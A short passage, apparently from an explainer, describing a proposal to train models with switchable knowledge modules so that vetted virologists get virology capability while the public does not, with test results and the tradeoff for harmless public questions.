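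They propose giving different users different versions of a model. With four modules, one training run provides 16 combinations, so a vetted virologist could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. In their tests, the model performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. This approach spares the virologist the collateral damage from removing virology, but a member of the public with a harmless question about viruses still gets the weaker model.
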